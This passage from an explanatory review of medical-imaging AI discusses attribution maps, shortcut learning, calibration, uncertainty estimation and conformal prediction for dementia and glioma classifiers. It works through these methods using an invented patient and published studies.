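| Grad-CAM | 2% | 0.16 | 0.0 |

Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation tests, scored best on location. This may be because a method that traces edges will often mark a clearly outlined tumour, whether or not the network used it. SmoothGrad ranked second to last of the 16 methods on location and fourth on the deletion test, and the surgeons liked its maps best.

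SmoothGrad's 3% seems to contradict the Biobank results, perhaps because the two teams processed their maps differently. Siegel and colleagues hid everything below the 99th percentile before scoring, while Jin and colleagues kept all positive values. If a tumour covers 2% of an image and the map is five times as bright there as elsewhere, only about 9% of the map's total brightness lies inside the tumour, although a viewer would see the tumour stand out. Hiding the faint background raises that share to 100%. The networks and tasks also differed, so the processing may not be the whole explanation.

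A method's ranking therefore depends partly on how researchers score it. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) describes a critical lack of validated measures for explanations in medical imaging. Until researchers agree on a measure, calling a product's mapping method "the best" means little without saying which measure was used.

Jin and colleagues also examined whether an implausible map is a sign of a wrong answer. For 12 of the 16 methods, how well maps of real tumours fitted the tumour and the important sequences differed significantly between the network's right and wrong answers. But the scores overlapped so much that a doctor could not reliably use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. The surgeons also disagreed about which maps were good, with agreement of 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. There were only six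 surgeons, all residents or fellows. They tended to assume that the maps were fully faithful and to accept or reject the network's answer on that basis.

### When the best model uses a healthy region

Even a perfectly faithful map can mark a region that has nothing to do with the disease. An example that goes back to work by Haufe and colleagues in 2014 needs only two measurements:

region 1 = disease signal + noise

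region 2 = the same noise

region 1 − region 2 = disease signal

The best model subtracts region 2 from region 1, which removes the noise. If the noise varies as much as the signal and is unrelated to it, region 1 alone accounts for half of the variation in the signal, while the difference between the regions accounts for all of it. Region 2 has no relation to the disease, but the model gives it a weight of −1, equal in size to region 1's weight of +1. A gradient map that ignores the signs shows both regions as equally important. Clark and colleagues call a feature like region 2 a suppressor.

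Head size can have this effect in a brain scan. Suppose a patient's hippocampus is 3 units smaller than average, 2 because of disease and 1 because her head is small. A region that the disease spares is also 1 unit smaller because of her head size. The model subtracts the second difference from the first and gets 2, the correct score for the disease. The map highlights both regions because the model uses both, so a neurologist who took it as a picture of the disease would wrongly conclude that the disease had reached both.

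Researchers disagree about what a map should show here. Clark and colleagues draw on earlier work in which a feature can count as important only if it is statistically linked to the diagnosis, and region 2 has no such link. Siegel and colleagues regard suppressors as a technical detail of how a model works, and think maps for biomedical use should prioritize regions directly connected to the target.

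For the invented patient, however, a map that leaves out region 2 could hide a serious error. If her infarct had destroyed another 2 units of that region, the model would subtract 3 from 3, return a score of 0 and miss the disease. A neurologist who knew that the model relied on region 2 would have reason to distrust that score.

Suppressors also complicate the Biobank test. A corrected volume is the part of a measurement that the rest of the brain doesn't predict, so a network may need information from the rest of the brain to estimate it. Blanking out the target would not reveal this. In Haufe's example, removing region 1 leaves the model with only noise, and its R² also falls to zero. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that relevance outside the target could arise in this way, so some of the "false positives" may be faithful. Suppression doesn't explain why Grad-CAM often missed the one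 region the network required.

### Shortcuts in brain scans

A shortcut is a more serious problem than a suppressor, because the model treats the wrong feature as evidence of disease. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that a network can perform well by using irrelevant features if the training set is biased. The Paris hospital classifiers, for example, relied partly on image quality and contrast agent.

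Preprocessing can also introduce a shortcut. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) compared networks trained on ordinary aligned scans with those trained on scans without the skull. Accuracy was about the same, at 72% and 73%. The researchers then made every voxel black or white, which removes shades of grey within the tissue and leaves only shapes. At the highest of three cut-offs, AUROC was 69% with the skull and 68% without it, compared with 72% and 73% for the greyscale images. At the two lower cut-offs, performance was close to chance.

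The networks evidently needed little more than shape, provided the cut-off preserved the right shapes. Removing the skull from the image gives the brain a new, sharp outline that depends partly on the software. But Alzheimer's disease also changes the outline by shrinking the brain, so shape is not necessarily a shortcut. The accuracy figures alone can't separate the effects of the disease from those of the software.

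Some features are hard to classify as either a shortcut or a sign of the disease. Ventricles often enlarge in Alzheimer's disease, so a network may use them in place of the hippocampus and be right in most patients. They can also enlarge when a stroke destroys tissue beside them. A faithful map would mark the woman's ventricles, but it could not show the neurologist why they had enlarged.

Attribution maps are least useful for shortcuts that affect the whole image. Clark and colleagues trained a network to separate animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animal pictures and brightening half of the vehicle pictures. Its AUROC fell from 97% on similar pictures to 64% on pictures whose brightness didn't depend on the class. But how much importance most attribution methods gave to brightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was. Motion blur is a similar problem because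 it has no single location for a map to mark.

In both experiments, a new test set revealed the shortcut more clearly than the maps did. Accuracy fell when the watermark or the brightness was equally common in both classes. A developer can check for reliance on blur in the same way, by testing a dementia classifier on patients and healthy people whose scans are equally blurred. If accuracy falls sharply, the classifier has been relying on blur, whatever its maps look like.

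### The invented patient's map

The neurologist needs to know which method produced the map and whether anyone has tested that method on a network like the hospital's. A dark hippocampus on a standard Grad-CAM map is no evidence that the network made no use of it, given the 6% in the Biobank test. On a relevance propagation map made with the usual rules, colour around the ventricles deserves little weight.

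A SmoothGrad map with a bright hippocampus would be better evidence. In the Biobank test, the method found the hippocampus in 99% of people when the network relied on it, and it seldom marked distant regions for most other targets. The neurologist could reasonably conclude that the score was sensitive to the hippocampus. But blur could also have produced the colour, so she can measure the hippocampus herself, preferably on a second scan without movement. If its volume is normal for the patient's age, its brightness on the map does not support the diagnosis.

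Colour over the infarct should prompt a check, but the map does not show that the infarct caused the high score. The hospital could run the swap test, replacing the infarct with healthy tissue from another person's scan. If the score fell from 0.87 to 0.40, the infarct probably accounted for much of the original score. If it stayed near 0.87, the neurologist would have less reason to worry that the infarct had raised it. The edit may itself affect the score by making the scan unnatural, so it is worth repeating the test with tissue from several people.

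If the map shows nothing over the infarct, she still can't rule out that the infarct affected the score. The swap test is useful here too, because it measures that effect directly.

To test the effect of movement, the developer could add simulated movement of about the same severity to sharp scans of other patients and see how the scores change. If the average score rose from 0.60 to 0.85, that would be a strong reason to scan the woman again before relying on her score of 0.87.

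## How does a classifier measure its doubt about one case, and does that doubt find its errors?

The neurologist's last question about her patient is whether the system can indicate when it may be wrong. The score gives some indication, since 0.51 is less certain than 0.99. But a score of 0.87 means an 87% chance of Alzheimer's disease only if the classifier is well calibrated, which ordinary training doesn't ensure.

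Training adjusts the network to give the correct diagnosis as high a score as possible. Once the network classifies nearly all the training cases correctly, training can still raise those scores by widening the gap between the raw numbers for the two classes. Doubling that gap from 1.9 to 3.8 raises a score from 0.87 to 0.98, although the scan contains no new evidence of disease. The network then gives similarly inflated scores to some wrong diagnoses in new patients. *Diffusion MRI with machine learning*, a review of methods for scans that track the movement of water in the brain, calls such overconfidence in deep networks well documented.

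### Calibration and temperature scaling

To measure calibration, developers sort the test cases into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of answers that were right. A plot of one against the other, called a reliability diagram, follows the diagonal if the two agree. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the gaps into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average score in bin b|

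Here N is the number of test cases, n_b is the number in bin b, and "score" means the score of the class the model chose. Suppose a classifier gives 50 patients an average score of 0.95 and classifies 80% of them correctly. It gives another 50 an average score of 0.65 and classifies 60% of them correctly. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.10.

A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. If 30% of a clinic's patients have the disease, a program that gives everyone a 30% chance has an ECE of zero but can't tell any two patients apart. The ECE is also an average, so badly inflated scores for patients with old infarcts would hardly affect it if such patients were rare.

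Like the predictive values, calibration depends on how common the disease is. If a score of 0.87 means an 87% chance of Alzheimer's disease in a study where half the participants have it, the same score means only a 43% chance in a clinic where a tenth of patients have it. This assumes that each group, sick and healthy, has the same distribution of scores in both places.

The usual repair, temperature scaling, divides both raw numbers by a constant T before the software computes the score:

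score = exp(*a*/T) / (exp(*a*/T) + exp(*b*/T))

The developer picks the T that best fits a set of held-out cases. With T = 2, the woman's 0.87 would become 0.72, and with T = 0.6 it would become 0.96. Temperature scaling doesn't change which class has the higher raw number, so it never corrects a wrong answer.

A low ECE can also hide a problem. *HybridDualPathNet* (2026) describes a network tested on 2,753 MRI slices from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The slices came from ADNI and from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.130 to 0.015, which is close to perfect. Yet the network was right about 91% of the Kaggle slices and only 59% of the ADNI slices, where it labelled most of the healthy ones as diseased. If its average score were 73% on both sets, matching its overall accuracy, that score would be about 18 points too low for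 Kaggle and 14 points too high for ADNI, and the two errors would cancel in the combined ECE.

According to the review *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026), Alzheimer's researchers seldom report calibration, and calibration often gets worse on data from a new source even when accuracy does not. One paper that does report calibration is *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (2026), which includes reliability diagrams for a model trained on ADNI and tested on AIBL and OASIS.

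### Running the same scan many times

A single score can't show whether a slightly different network would have given the same answer. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles produce several versions of the network and compare their scores.

Dropout began as a training technique in which software switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. Normally all the units are on when the finished network analyses a patient's scan. With Monte Carlo dropout, the software keeps switching units off at random, runs the same scan perhaps 30 times, and averages the scores. For a deep ensemble, the developer trains several networks, often five, on the same cases but from different random starting numbers, and averages their scores. Training an ensemble takes several times as much computation as training one network. A hospital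 can't add either method to a product without access to its network.

An average of 0.87 could come from 30 runs that each gave about 0.87, or from 26 runs near 1 and four near 0. Researchers use entropy, the measure of how evenly the scores spread over the classes, to tell these situations apart:

total uncertainty = −Σ p̄(c) ln p̄(c)

aleatoric part = average over all runs of [−Σ p(c) ln p(c)]

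epistemic part = total uncertainty − aleatoric part

Here p(c) is the score for class c in one run, p̄(c) is its average over all runs, and each sum covers all the classes. The aleatoric part is meant to capture ambiguity in the scan, and the epistemic part is meant to capture what the model has not learned. Two invented cases with the same average show the difference.

| Scores for Alzheimer's disease in four runs | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
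|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

In the first case, every version puts the scan exactly on the border between the two classes. More training cases would probably not help, but a different test, such as one for amyloid, might. In the second case, each version gives a firm answer, but the answers conflict. The training data evidently allowed more than one way to classify such a scan. Training on more cases like it might resolve the conflict, and until then a neuroradiologist should read the scan.

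Despite its name, the epistemic part measures only how much the versions disagree, so it stays small if they all have the same gap in what they learned.

With two classes, the total uncertainty also adds nothing to the averaged score, because it depends only on how far that score is from 0.5. In a report that read "0.87, uncertainty 0.386", the second number would give the neurologist no new information unless it were split into its two parts.

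### A test on gliomas

In September 2026, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, published a detailed test of whether such measures find a network's errors. They trained a network on four MRI sequences from 1,466 patients and tested it on 236 patients from two collections that they had kept out of training. The network outlined each tumour, a task called segmentation, and answered three questions that doctors normally settle with a tissue sample:

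- Does the tumour have a mutation in the IDH gene, which usually goes with a better prognosis?
- Has it lost parts of chromosomes 1 and 19 (1p/19q co-deletion), which helps to define the type of glioma?
- Is it grade 2, 3 or 4?

The table gives the results for Monte Carlo dropout with 30 runs per scan. The last three columns show how often a randomly chosen error had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer; chance would give 50%. An outline counted as an error if its overlap with the reference outline was 0.70 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

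| Task | Cases | Error rate | Total uncertainty | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH status | 214 | 18% | 73% | 71% | 71% |
| 1p/19q status | 230 | 10% | 84% | 84% | 68% |
| Grade | 235 | 29% | 78% | 79% | 70% |
| Tumour outline | 236 | 17% | 95% | 96% | 95% |

For IDH status, then, the uncertainty does help find errors. If a radiologist reviewed the cases from most to least uncertain, on average about 42% of those read so far would be errors, compared with 18% in a random order. But in roughly one in four pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one looks more certain. The 73% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 62% to 82%, because it is based on only about 38 errors.

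The result for the outlines is much better, but it depends on which voxels are included in the average. Uncertainty averaged over the voxels inside the predicted tumour had a correlation of −0.83 with the quality of the outline, while uncertainty averaged over the whole brain had a correlation of about zero. Most of the brain is plainly not tumour, so the many certain voxels masked the uncertain ones. Averaging over the whole brain could hide the uncertainty around a small infarct in the same way.

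The network's accuracy of 0.90 for 1p/19q status is misleading. Of the 230 tumours, 205 had no co-deletion, so a program that always answered "intact" would score 0.89. The network's balanced accuracy was only 0.56. Together, these figures imply that it recognised about three of the 25 co-deleted tumours.

Nearly all the errors were co-deleted tumours that the network had called intact. With two classes, uncertainty is how close the predicted probability is to 0.5. The 84% for ranking errors above correct answers therefore measured almost the same thing as the network's ordinary AUROC of 85% for ranking co-deleted tumours above intact ones. A lower threshold for "co-deleted" would have used the same information without any measure of uncertainty.

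Mosquera Rojas and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five networks, and an ensemble whose members each used dropout, which takes 150 runs per scan. The choice of method made little difference. Errors were ranked as more uncertain than correct answers 72 to 73% of the time for IDH status, 81 to 84% for 1p/19q, 78 to 80% for grade and 94 to 96% for the outlines, and no method was best on every task and measure. They compared only these three methods, so we can't tell how much any of them improves on the score from one ordinary run.

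Splitting the uncertainty didn't consistently help to find errors either. For 1p/19q status and grade, the epistemic part alone did worse than the total. The aleatoric part was larger for all three diagnoses, perhaps because a tumour's genes affect its appearance only indirectly, while the epistemic part was larger for the outlines. The larger part didn't reliably find more errors for either task. The split may still help a developer decide whether to collect more cases, but it would not have improved the order in which a radiologist checked existing ones.

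The team then tried combining information from different tasks, because a network that outlines a tumour badly might also misclassify its genetic status. Patients whose IDH status or grade was misclassified did have worse outlines on average. A "trust score" added the uncertainty about the outline to the uncertainty about the diagnosis, giving more weight to whichever had been better at finding errors. The score was slightly better at finding errors than the diagnosis uncertainty alone for 1p/19q status, slightly worse for grade, and gave no clear gain for IDH status.

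Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to one patient. The team chose the share of units to switch off, 25%, from results on the same test patients, which may make the dropout figures a little too favourable. They also found that average uncertainty levelled off after 20 to 30 runs, but did not test whether each patient keeps the same place in the ranking when the runs are repeated. That matters because a patient's referral to a specialist shouldn't depend on which random numbers the software drew.

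### Answering only the surer cases

A hospital can use selective prediction, in which the model answers only when its uncertainty is low enough and the other scans go to a radiologist. Suppose a model's predictions for ten patients are ranked from most to least certain, and the fourth and ninth are wrong.

| Patients the model answers | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2 | 20% |
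| The surest eight | 1 | 13% |
| The surest four | 1 | 25% |
| The surest three | 0 | 0% |

Referring two patients removes one of the two errors. Removing the other would take seven referrals, because the model's uncertainty was lower for that patient than for most of those it classified correctly.

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among the answered cases (the risk) against the share of cases answered (the coverage). The area under the curve is the average error rate over all possible cut-offs, so a smaller area is better. In the next table, the middle column gives the areas that Mosquera Rojas and colleagues measured with dropout. The other two columns are calculated from the error rates and give the areas for a random ranking and for one that puts every error last.

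| Diagnosis | Random ranking | Measured | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDH status | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1p/19q status | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Grade | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

For IDH status, using uncertainty gave about half of the possible improvement. The 1p/19q figure is again misleading because the network called only about five tumours co-deleted. A hospital that accepted its surest answers would get many "intact" results, most of them correct, but almost no help finding co-deletions.

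Evidence from Alzheimer's classifiers is thinner. *Achieving multi-modal brain disease diagnosis performance using only single-modal images* reports that wrong answers had higher average uncertainty than right ones, both in ADNI and in a hospital dataset, and that accuracy fell as patients with less certain predictions were included. In *HybridDualPathNet*, keeping only the 90% of slices with the most certain predictions raised accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%. In a batch of 1,000 slices, this would refer 100 and catch about 54 of the 267 or so errors. The referrals would be well chosen, since more than half would be errors, but about four fifths of all errors would remain. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, notes that researchers rarely quantify this trade-off in medical imaging.

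Whether the hypothetical patient gets a result would depend on the cut-off. Her score for the chosen class is 0.87, so a system that requires at least 0.80 would report a result, while one that requires at least 0.90 would refer her. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of Alzheimer's research, advises against assuming that one cut-off will work in every setting, so the community hospital would need to check the developer's cut-off on its own patients.

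### Brain-age models that give a range

Some models estimate a person's age from a brain scan, and researchers treat a brain that looks older than the person's actual age as a possible sign of disease. For these models, uncertainty is a range of ages. The model in *Imaging-derived biological age across multiple organs links to mortality*, for example, produces a bell curve for each person instead of a single age. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Brain Age Predictions via Conformal Prediction* (Samanta, Shafiei and colleagues, 2026) reports ranges about seven years wide that contained the true age of roughly 91% of people aged 6 to 22.

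Hahn, Ernsting and colleagues (2022), in *An uncertainty-aware, shareable, and transparent neural network architecture for brain-age modeling*, trained a network to predict age using scans from 10,691 people in a German population study. To measure aleatoric uncertainty, the network estimates several percentiles of the possible ages for a scan, such as the age below which 10% of people with similar scans would fall. To measure epistemic uncertainty, it repeats these estimates with dropout. The median error was 2.9 years at recruitment centres left out of training and between 3.5 and 4.6 years in three outside samples.

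The ranges were about as wide as they should have been in the German study and in one outside sample. In the other two outside samples, they were better than those of an older method. Ranges based on only one of the two parts of the uncertainty were too narrow. This is consistent with the glioma study, where uncertainty was needed only to rank cases, which one part or the total can do. A range must also be the right width, and leaving out a source of error makes it too narrow.

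Hahn and colleagues then divided each person's brain-age gap, the difference between estimated and actual age, by the uncertainty of the estimate. After this adjustment, a link between the gap and body mass index was no longer significant (the p-value rose from 0.008 to 0.70), while a difference between people with major depression and the general population became significant (the p-value fell from 0.20 to 0.018). They conclude that the adjustment removes false findings and reveals real ones, but the examples show only that it can reverse a conclusion, because nobody knows independently which findings are true. *MRI-derived estimation of biological aging in patients with affective disorders* has since used the same network to follow patients with mood disorders over nine years.

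### New scanners and hospitals

Hahn and colleagues also tested their network on 179 people aged 18 to 28 from a Beijing dataset. The error was 8.4 years, nearly three times as large as in the German study. Ranges wide enough for the German participants would have missed the true age of many of these people. An uncertainty measure is most useful if it rises in such cases, but tests of this have had mixed results.

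The most encouraging study is *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026). It describes a model trained on ADNI to forecast hippocampal volume and two clinical ratings, then tested on 300 patients from a different collection, OASIS-3. In theory, only epistemic uncertainty should rise on unfamiliar patients. It was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high as in ADNI, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed within 10% of its ADNI level. Many OASIS-3 patients lacked some of the measurements, and the researchers filled the gaps with averages. They think this made the new patients look more familiar than they were, so the true rise could be larger. But a higher average for a whole cohort doesn't show that the model was most uncertain about the patients it got wrong.

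Movement may be harder to detect. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) compared several programs' outlines of the same hippocampus and treated disagreement as uncertainty. Disagreement was higher on clinically unusable scans than on medium-quality ones, but did not differ significantly between medium and good scans. The invented patient moved somewhat, and her scan is probably of medium quality, so a measure like this might not rise for her. The diffusion-MRI review describes a related problem. When scans are noisy, classical methods give more variable estimates, but learned models can still give deceptively precise ones.

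In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) report the starkest negative result, though for retinal scans. They trained networks to distinguish a normal retina from three diseases, then added images from elsewhere. The table shows how often each measure gave a new image higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

| Measure | Same diseases, new source | Unfamiliar retinal diseases | Chest X-rays |
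|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one ordinary run | 67% | 39% | 83% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 66% | 39% | 84% |
| Deep ensemble | 74% | 50% | 90% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 96% | 98% | 100% |

Dropout gave lower uncertainty scores for unseen diseases than for familiar images, and the ensemble told the two apart no better than chance. Running dropout thirty or more times would also add little here, since one ordinary run gave almost the same figures. Wang and colleagues' own method does far better because it measures how badly a second network rebuilds the image, which makes it closer to the separate detectors of unusual scans than to dropout. But it also reached 96% on familiar diseases from a new source, so it may have responded more to the source of the images than to the diseases.

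### Errors on which every run agrees

Dropout and ensembles can miss an error because their versions of the network share a design, a set of training scans and the labels on those scans. If most dementia patients in the training set moved during the scan, all five networks in an ensemble can learn to treat blur as a sign of dementia. Given the woman's blurred scan, they might return 0.85, 0.86, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.89. Even if her hippocampus is healthy, the epistemic part is then close to zero, at about 0.001, because all five networks make the same mistake.

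Networks could plausibly share shortcuts of this kind because they easily pick up small differences between scanners and hospitals. *Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025) cites work on pneumonia in which a network identified the hospital system a chest X-ray came from with over 99.9% accuracy. If pneumonia is more common at one hospital, every network trained on those images can improve its predictions during training by using that difference.

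A scan can also receive a more extreme score because it is unusual. In the two-volume model from the discussion of attribution, a hippocampus two standard deviations below average and slightly large ventricles gave a score of 0.92. If an infarct had destroyed most of the hippocampus, leaving its volume six standard deviations below average, the same weights would give a raw number of 6.5 and a score above 0.99. The score would rise even though the cause is a stroke and perhaps no one in the training set had a hippocampus that small. Other versions of the model with slightly different weights would give similar scores, because each would extend the same trend beyond the data.

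The ADNI errors in *HybridDualPathNet* could be of this kind. The network classified about 60% of the healthy ADNI slices as diseased and missed only 2 to 3% of the diseased ones. Such one-sided errors suggest that the network learned a rule that doesn't fit the new images, and versions that had all learned that rule would make the same errors.

Developers can count the errors among a classifier's most confident answers, separately for each hospital and type of patient. Wang and colleagues report one such figure, the error rate among cases in the lowest tenth of the uncertainty scale. The count requires a fair number of patients whose diagnosis is known from other evidence. If a hospital checked 60 confident answers and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%. If none of the 60 patients had an old infarct, the result would be weak evidence about the woman's scan.

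### Tracing uncertainty to a feature

Most uncertainty measures show how uncertain a model is, but not why. Salvi and colleagues therefore argue in a position paper that developers should combine them with explanations. Knowing the reason would help the neurologist choose what to do next. She would repeat the scan if blur had made the model uncertain, and order an amyloid test if the cause was a hippocampus of borderline size.

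Wang and colleagues' method tries to supply one. It multiplies the error in rebuilding each feature by that feature's importance to the prediction, and the products add up to the total uncertainty:

uncertainty from feature *i* = |actual value − rebuilt value| × importance of feature *i*

In one example, a model for lung cancer screening wrongly predicted cancer in a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank. The total uncertainty was 0.92, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist said a yes-or-no answer was not enough and doctors would need to know how much he smoked. The total alone would not have prompted this practical suggestion.

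Brain scans are a harder case because they have millions of voxels, whereas a questionnaire has twenty or so features that each mean something to a doctor. The importance values come from a gradient method related to Integrated Gradients, so a map of uncertainty can mark the wrong region for the same reasons as any other attribution map. The method also divides up only the uncertainty it has measured. If the second network had learned from many blurred scans and so rebuilt the woman's blurred scan well, the map would show almost nothing, even if the 0.87 was badly wrong.

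## Can an error rate be guaranteed for an individual patient?

Conformal prediction, unlike the uncertainty measures in the last section, comes with a guaranteed error rate. It replaces the single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses, built to contain the true one at a rate the hospital chooses in advance, such as 90%. The method needs only the classifier's probabilities and some patients with known diagnoses, so a hospital could add it to a product without access to the neural network's internals.

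### From 99 patients to a set of diagnoses

Suppose the hospital tolerates an error rate of 10% and has 99 calibration patients, people with a known diagnosis whose scans played no part in training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on each calibration patient and record a misfit, which is one minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. A patient with Alzheimer's disease who got 0.95 for it has a misfit of 0.05, and one who got 0.30 has a misfit of 0.70.
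2. Sort the 99 misfits from smallest to largest.
3. Take the misfit in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90 as the threshold, rounding the position up if it isn't a whole number.
4. For a new patient, calculate the misfit of each possible diagnosis as if it were the true one, and keep every diagnosis whose misfit is no larger than the threshold.

The table applies two thresholds to the 72-year-old woman and to a second, less clear-cut patient.

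| Probability of Alzheimer's disease / no Alzheimer's disease | Misfits | Set at a threshold of 0.60 | Set at a threshold of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 / 0.13 | 0.13 / 0.87 | Alzheimer's disease | Alzheimer's disease |
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.45 / 0.55 | Both | Neither |

If the set contains one diagnosis, the other fitted worse than the threshold allows. The neurologist can treat this much like an ordinary test result and combine it with the history and memory tests. If the set contains both, the classifier can't exclude either at the chosen error rate, so she needs other evidence, such as an amyloid test. The method assumes that exactly one label is true, so a set with both doesn't mean that the patient has two diseases.

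An empty set may simply mean that a scan is borderline. In the table, the set is empty only because 0.55 and 0.45 are both below 0.70, and plenty of ordinary borderline scans would get such probabilities. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, take an empty set as a sign that a case is very different from the training data. But an unusual scan with a confident score of 0.99 would get a single diagnosis. A scan with an empty set should therefore go to a radiologist, but a hospital still needs a separate check for unusual scans.

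With two diagnoses and this misfit, a threshold of 0.50 or more never produces an empty set, and a threshold below 0.50 never produces a set with both diagnoses. A threshold of 0.30 means that at least 90 of the 99 calibration patients got a probability of 0.70 or more for their true diagnosis. Such a classifier may already be wrong for fewer than 10% of patients. The method then raises the error rate to 10% by returning empty sets, which count as errors. The hospital could choose a lower error rate instead. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study that uses the same misfit, replaces every empty set with a set of both labels.

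### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. Add the new patient to the 99 calibration patients and sort all 100 by the misfit of their true diagnosis. If the new patient is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, her misfit has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case her true diagnosis is in the set. For *n* calibration patients and a tolerated error rate α, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025), in *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, give both limits:

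1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true diagnosis) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true diagnosis. With 99 patients, it is between 90% and 91% on average, though the upper limit assumes that no two misfits are equal. The argument also holds for a poor classifier. Its misfits are large and its threshold is high, so it reaches 90% by listing both diagnoses for most patients.

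The probability in the formula is an average over new patients and possible calibration groups. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that an unlucky group can give poor coverage. If many hospitals each used 99 calibration patients, about one in 30 would get a threshold that covers less than 84% of its future patients. With 1,000 calibration patients, coverage would usually be within a percentage point or two of 90%.

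The 90% also isn't the chance that a single diagnosis is correct. Suppose overall coverage is exactly 90% and half of the patients get sets with both diagnoses, which can't be wrong. All the errors then fall on the other half, so one in five of their single diagnoses is wrong.

Coverage can also differ between kinds of patient. If it is 95% for four fifths of patients and 70% for the rest, the average is still 90%:

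0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

As with sensitivity, the average can hide poor results for patients with old infarcts. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* reports a smaller gap in a real test on pneumonia images, where standard conformal prediction covered 90.0% of 4,900 cases overall but only 84.2% of one class, compared with 92.0% of the other.

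Even the average error rate is not guaranteed if new patients are not exchangeable with the calibration patients. Olsson and colleagues tested this with prostate biopsies. On 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, they set the tolerated error rate at 0.1%. One prediction set missed the true answer, compared with 14 errors by the plain classifier, and 22% of the biopsies went to a pathologist. They then trained on slides from one scanner and tested on 449 slides digitised on both that scanner and another. Errors stayed within the tolerated rate on the training scanner but exceeded it on the other, even though the tissue was identical. A statistical test could detect the change from 49 slides, or from 10 to 12 when the laboratory differed too.

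Likewise, if the developer calibrated the dementia classifier on research scans of people without strokes, the promised 90% doesn't apply to the invented patient.

### Why the promise can't cover each patient separately

A neurologist would prefer a 90% guarantee for patients exactly like hers. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain why no method can give one in a useful form without further assumptions. In their example, a doctor predicts a range for how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. These ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25.

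No calibration patient has exactly the woman's scan. If the method may assume nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses, then people with exactly her scan might all have Alzheimer's disease, or none of them might, and no amount of data about people with other scans, however similar, can exclude either possibility. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at her exact scan must therefore allow for both. For numerical outcomes such as blood pressure, earlier work proved that such a method must give ranges of infinite average length at almost every exact scan. For two diagnoses, its set must nearly always include both.

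A method can meet the individual guarantee without using the scan. Suppose it randomly returns both diagnoses 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Every patient then has exactly a 90% chance that the set contains the true diagnosis, but the set never helps identify which diagnosis is correct.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker guarantee, which holds for every subgroup that makes up at least some minimum share of patients, whether or not anyone has thought of that subgroup. A crude way to achieve it is to require higher coverage overall. If at most 0.5% of all sets are wrong, then even if every error falls on the same twentieth of patients, the error rate among them is at most 10%. With this method, the hospital would need 99.5% coverage overall to guarantee 90% for any group that makes up at least a twentieth of patients. That takes at least 199 calibration patients, and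 most doubtful scans would get both diagnoses. The paper's main theorem shows that, for numerical outcomes, no method can do substantially better.

One option is to assume that people with similar scans have similar chances of disease. With enough data, a method can then estimate coverage from a patient's neighbours. The assumption is often reasonable, but somebody has to decide which scans count as similar, and an infarct near the hippocampus may matter more than a large difference in head size. The data requirement also grows with the number of features. If 512 numbers describe each scan and there are 255 or fewer patients, a guarantee for every sufficiently common neighbourhood can't be any better than the crude approach, according to another of the paper's theorems.

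### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A hospital can also choose groups in advance and give each its own threshold, which is usually called Mondrian conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction in Clinical Medical Sciences* (Vazquez and Facelli, 2022), a review of 14 clinical applications, recommends it when one class is much rarer than another.

If the groups are the diagnoses, the method calculates one threshold from the patients with Alzheimer's disease and another from those without it. Each group then has its own 90% guarantee, which would correct an imbalance like the one in the pneumonia images. These guarantees also hold in a place where the disease is more or less common, provided that scans of people with the disease look the same there, and so do scans of people without it. But the 90% for Alzheimer's disease is still an average over everyone who has it, with or without an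 infarct.

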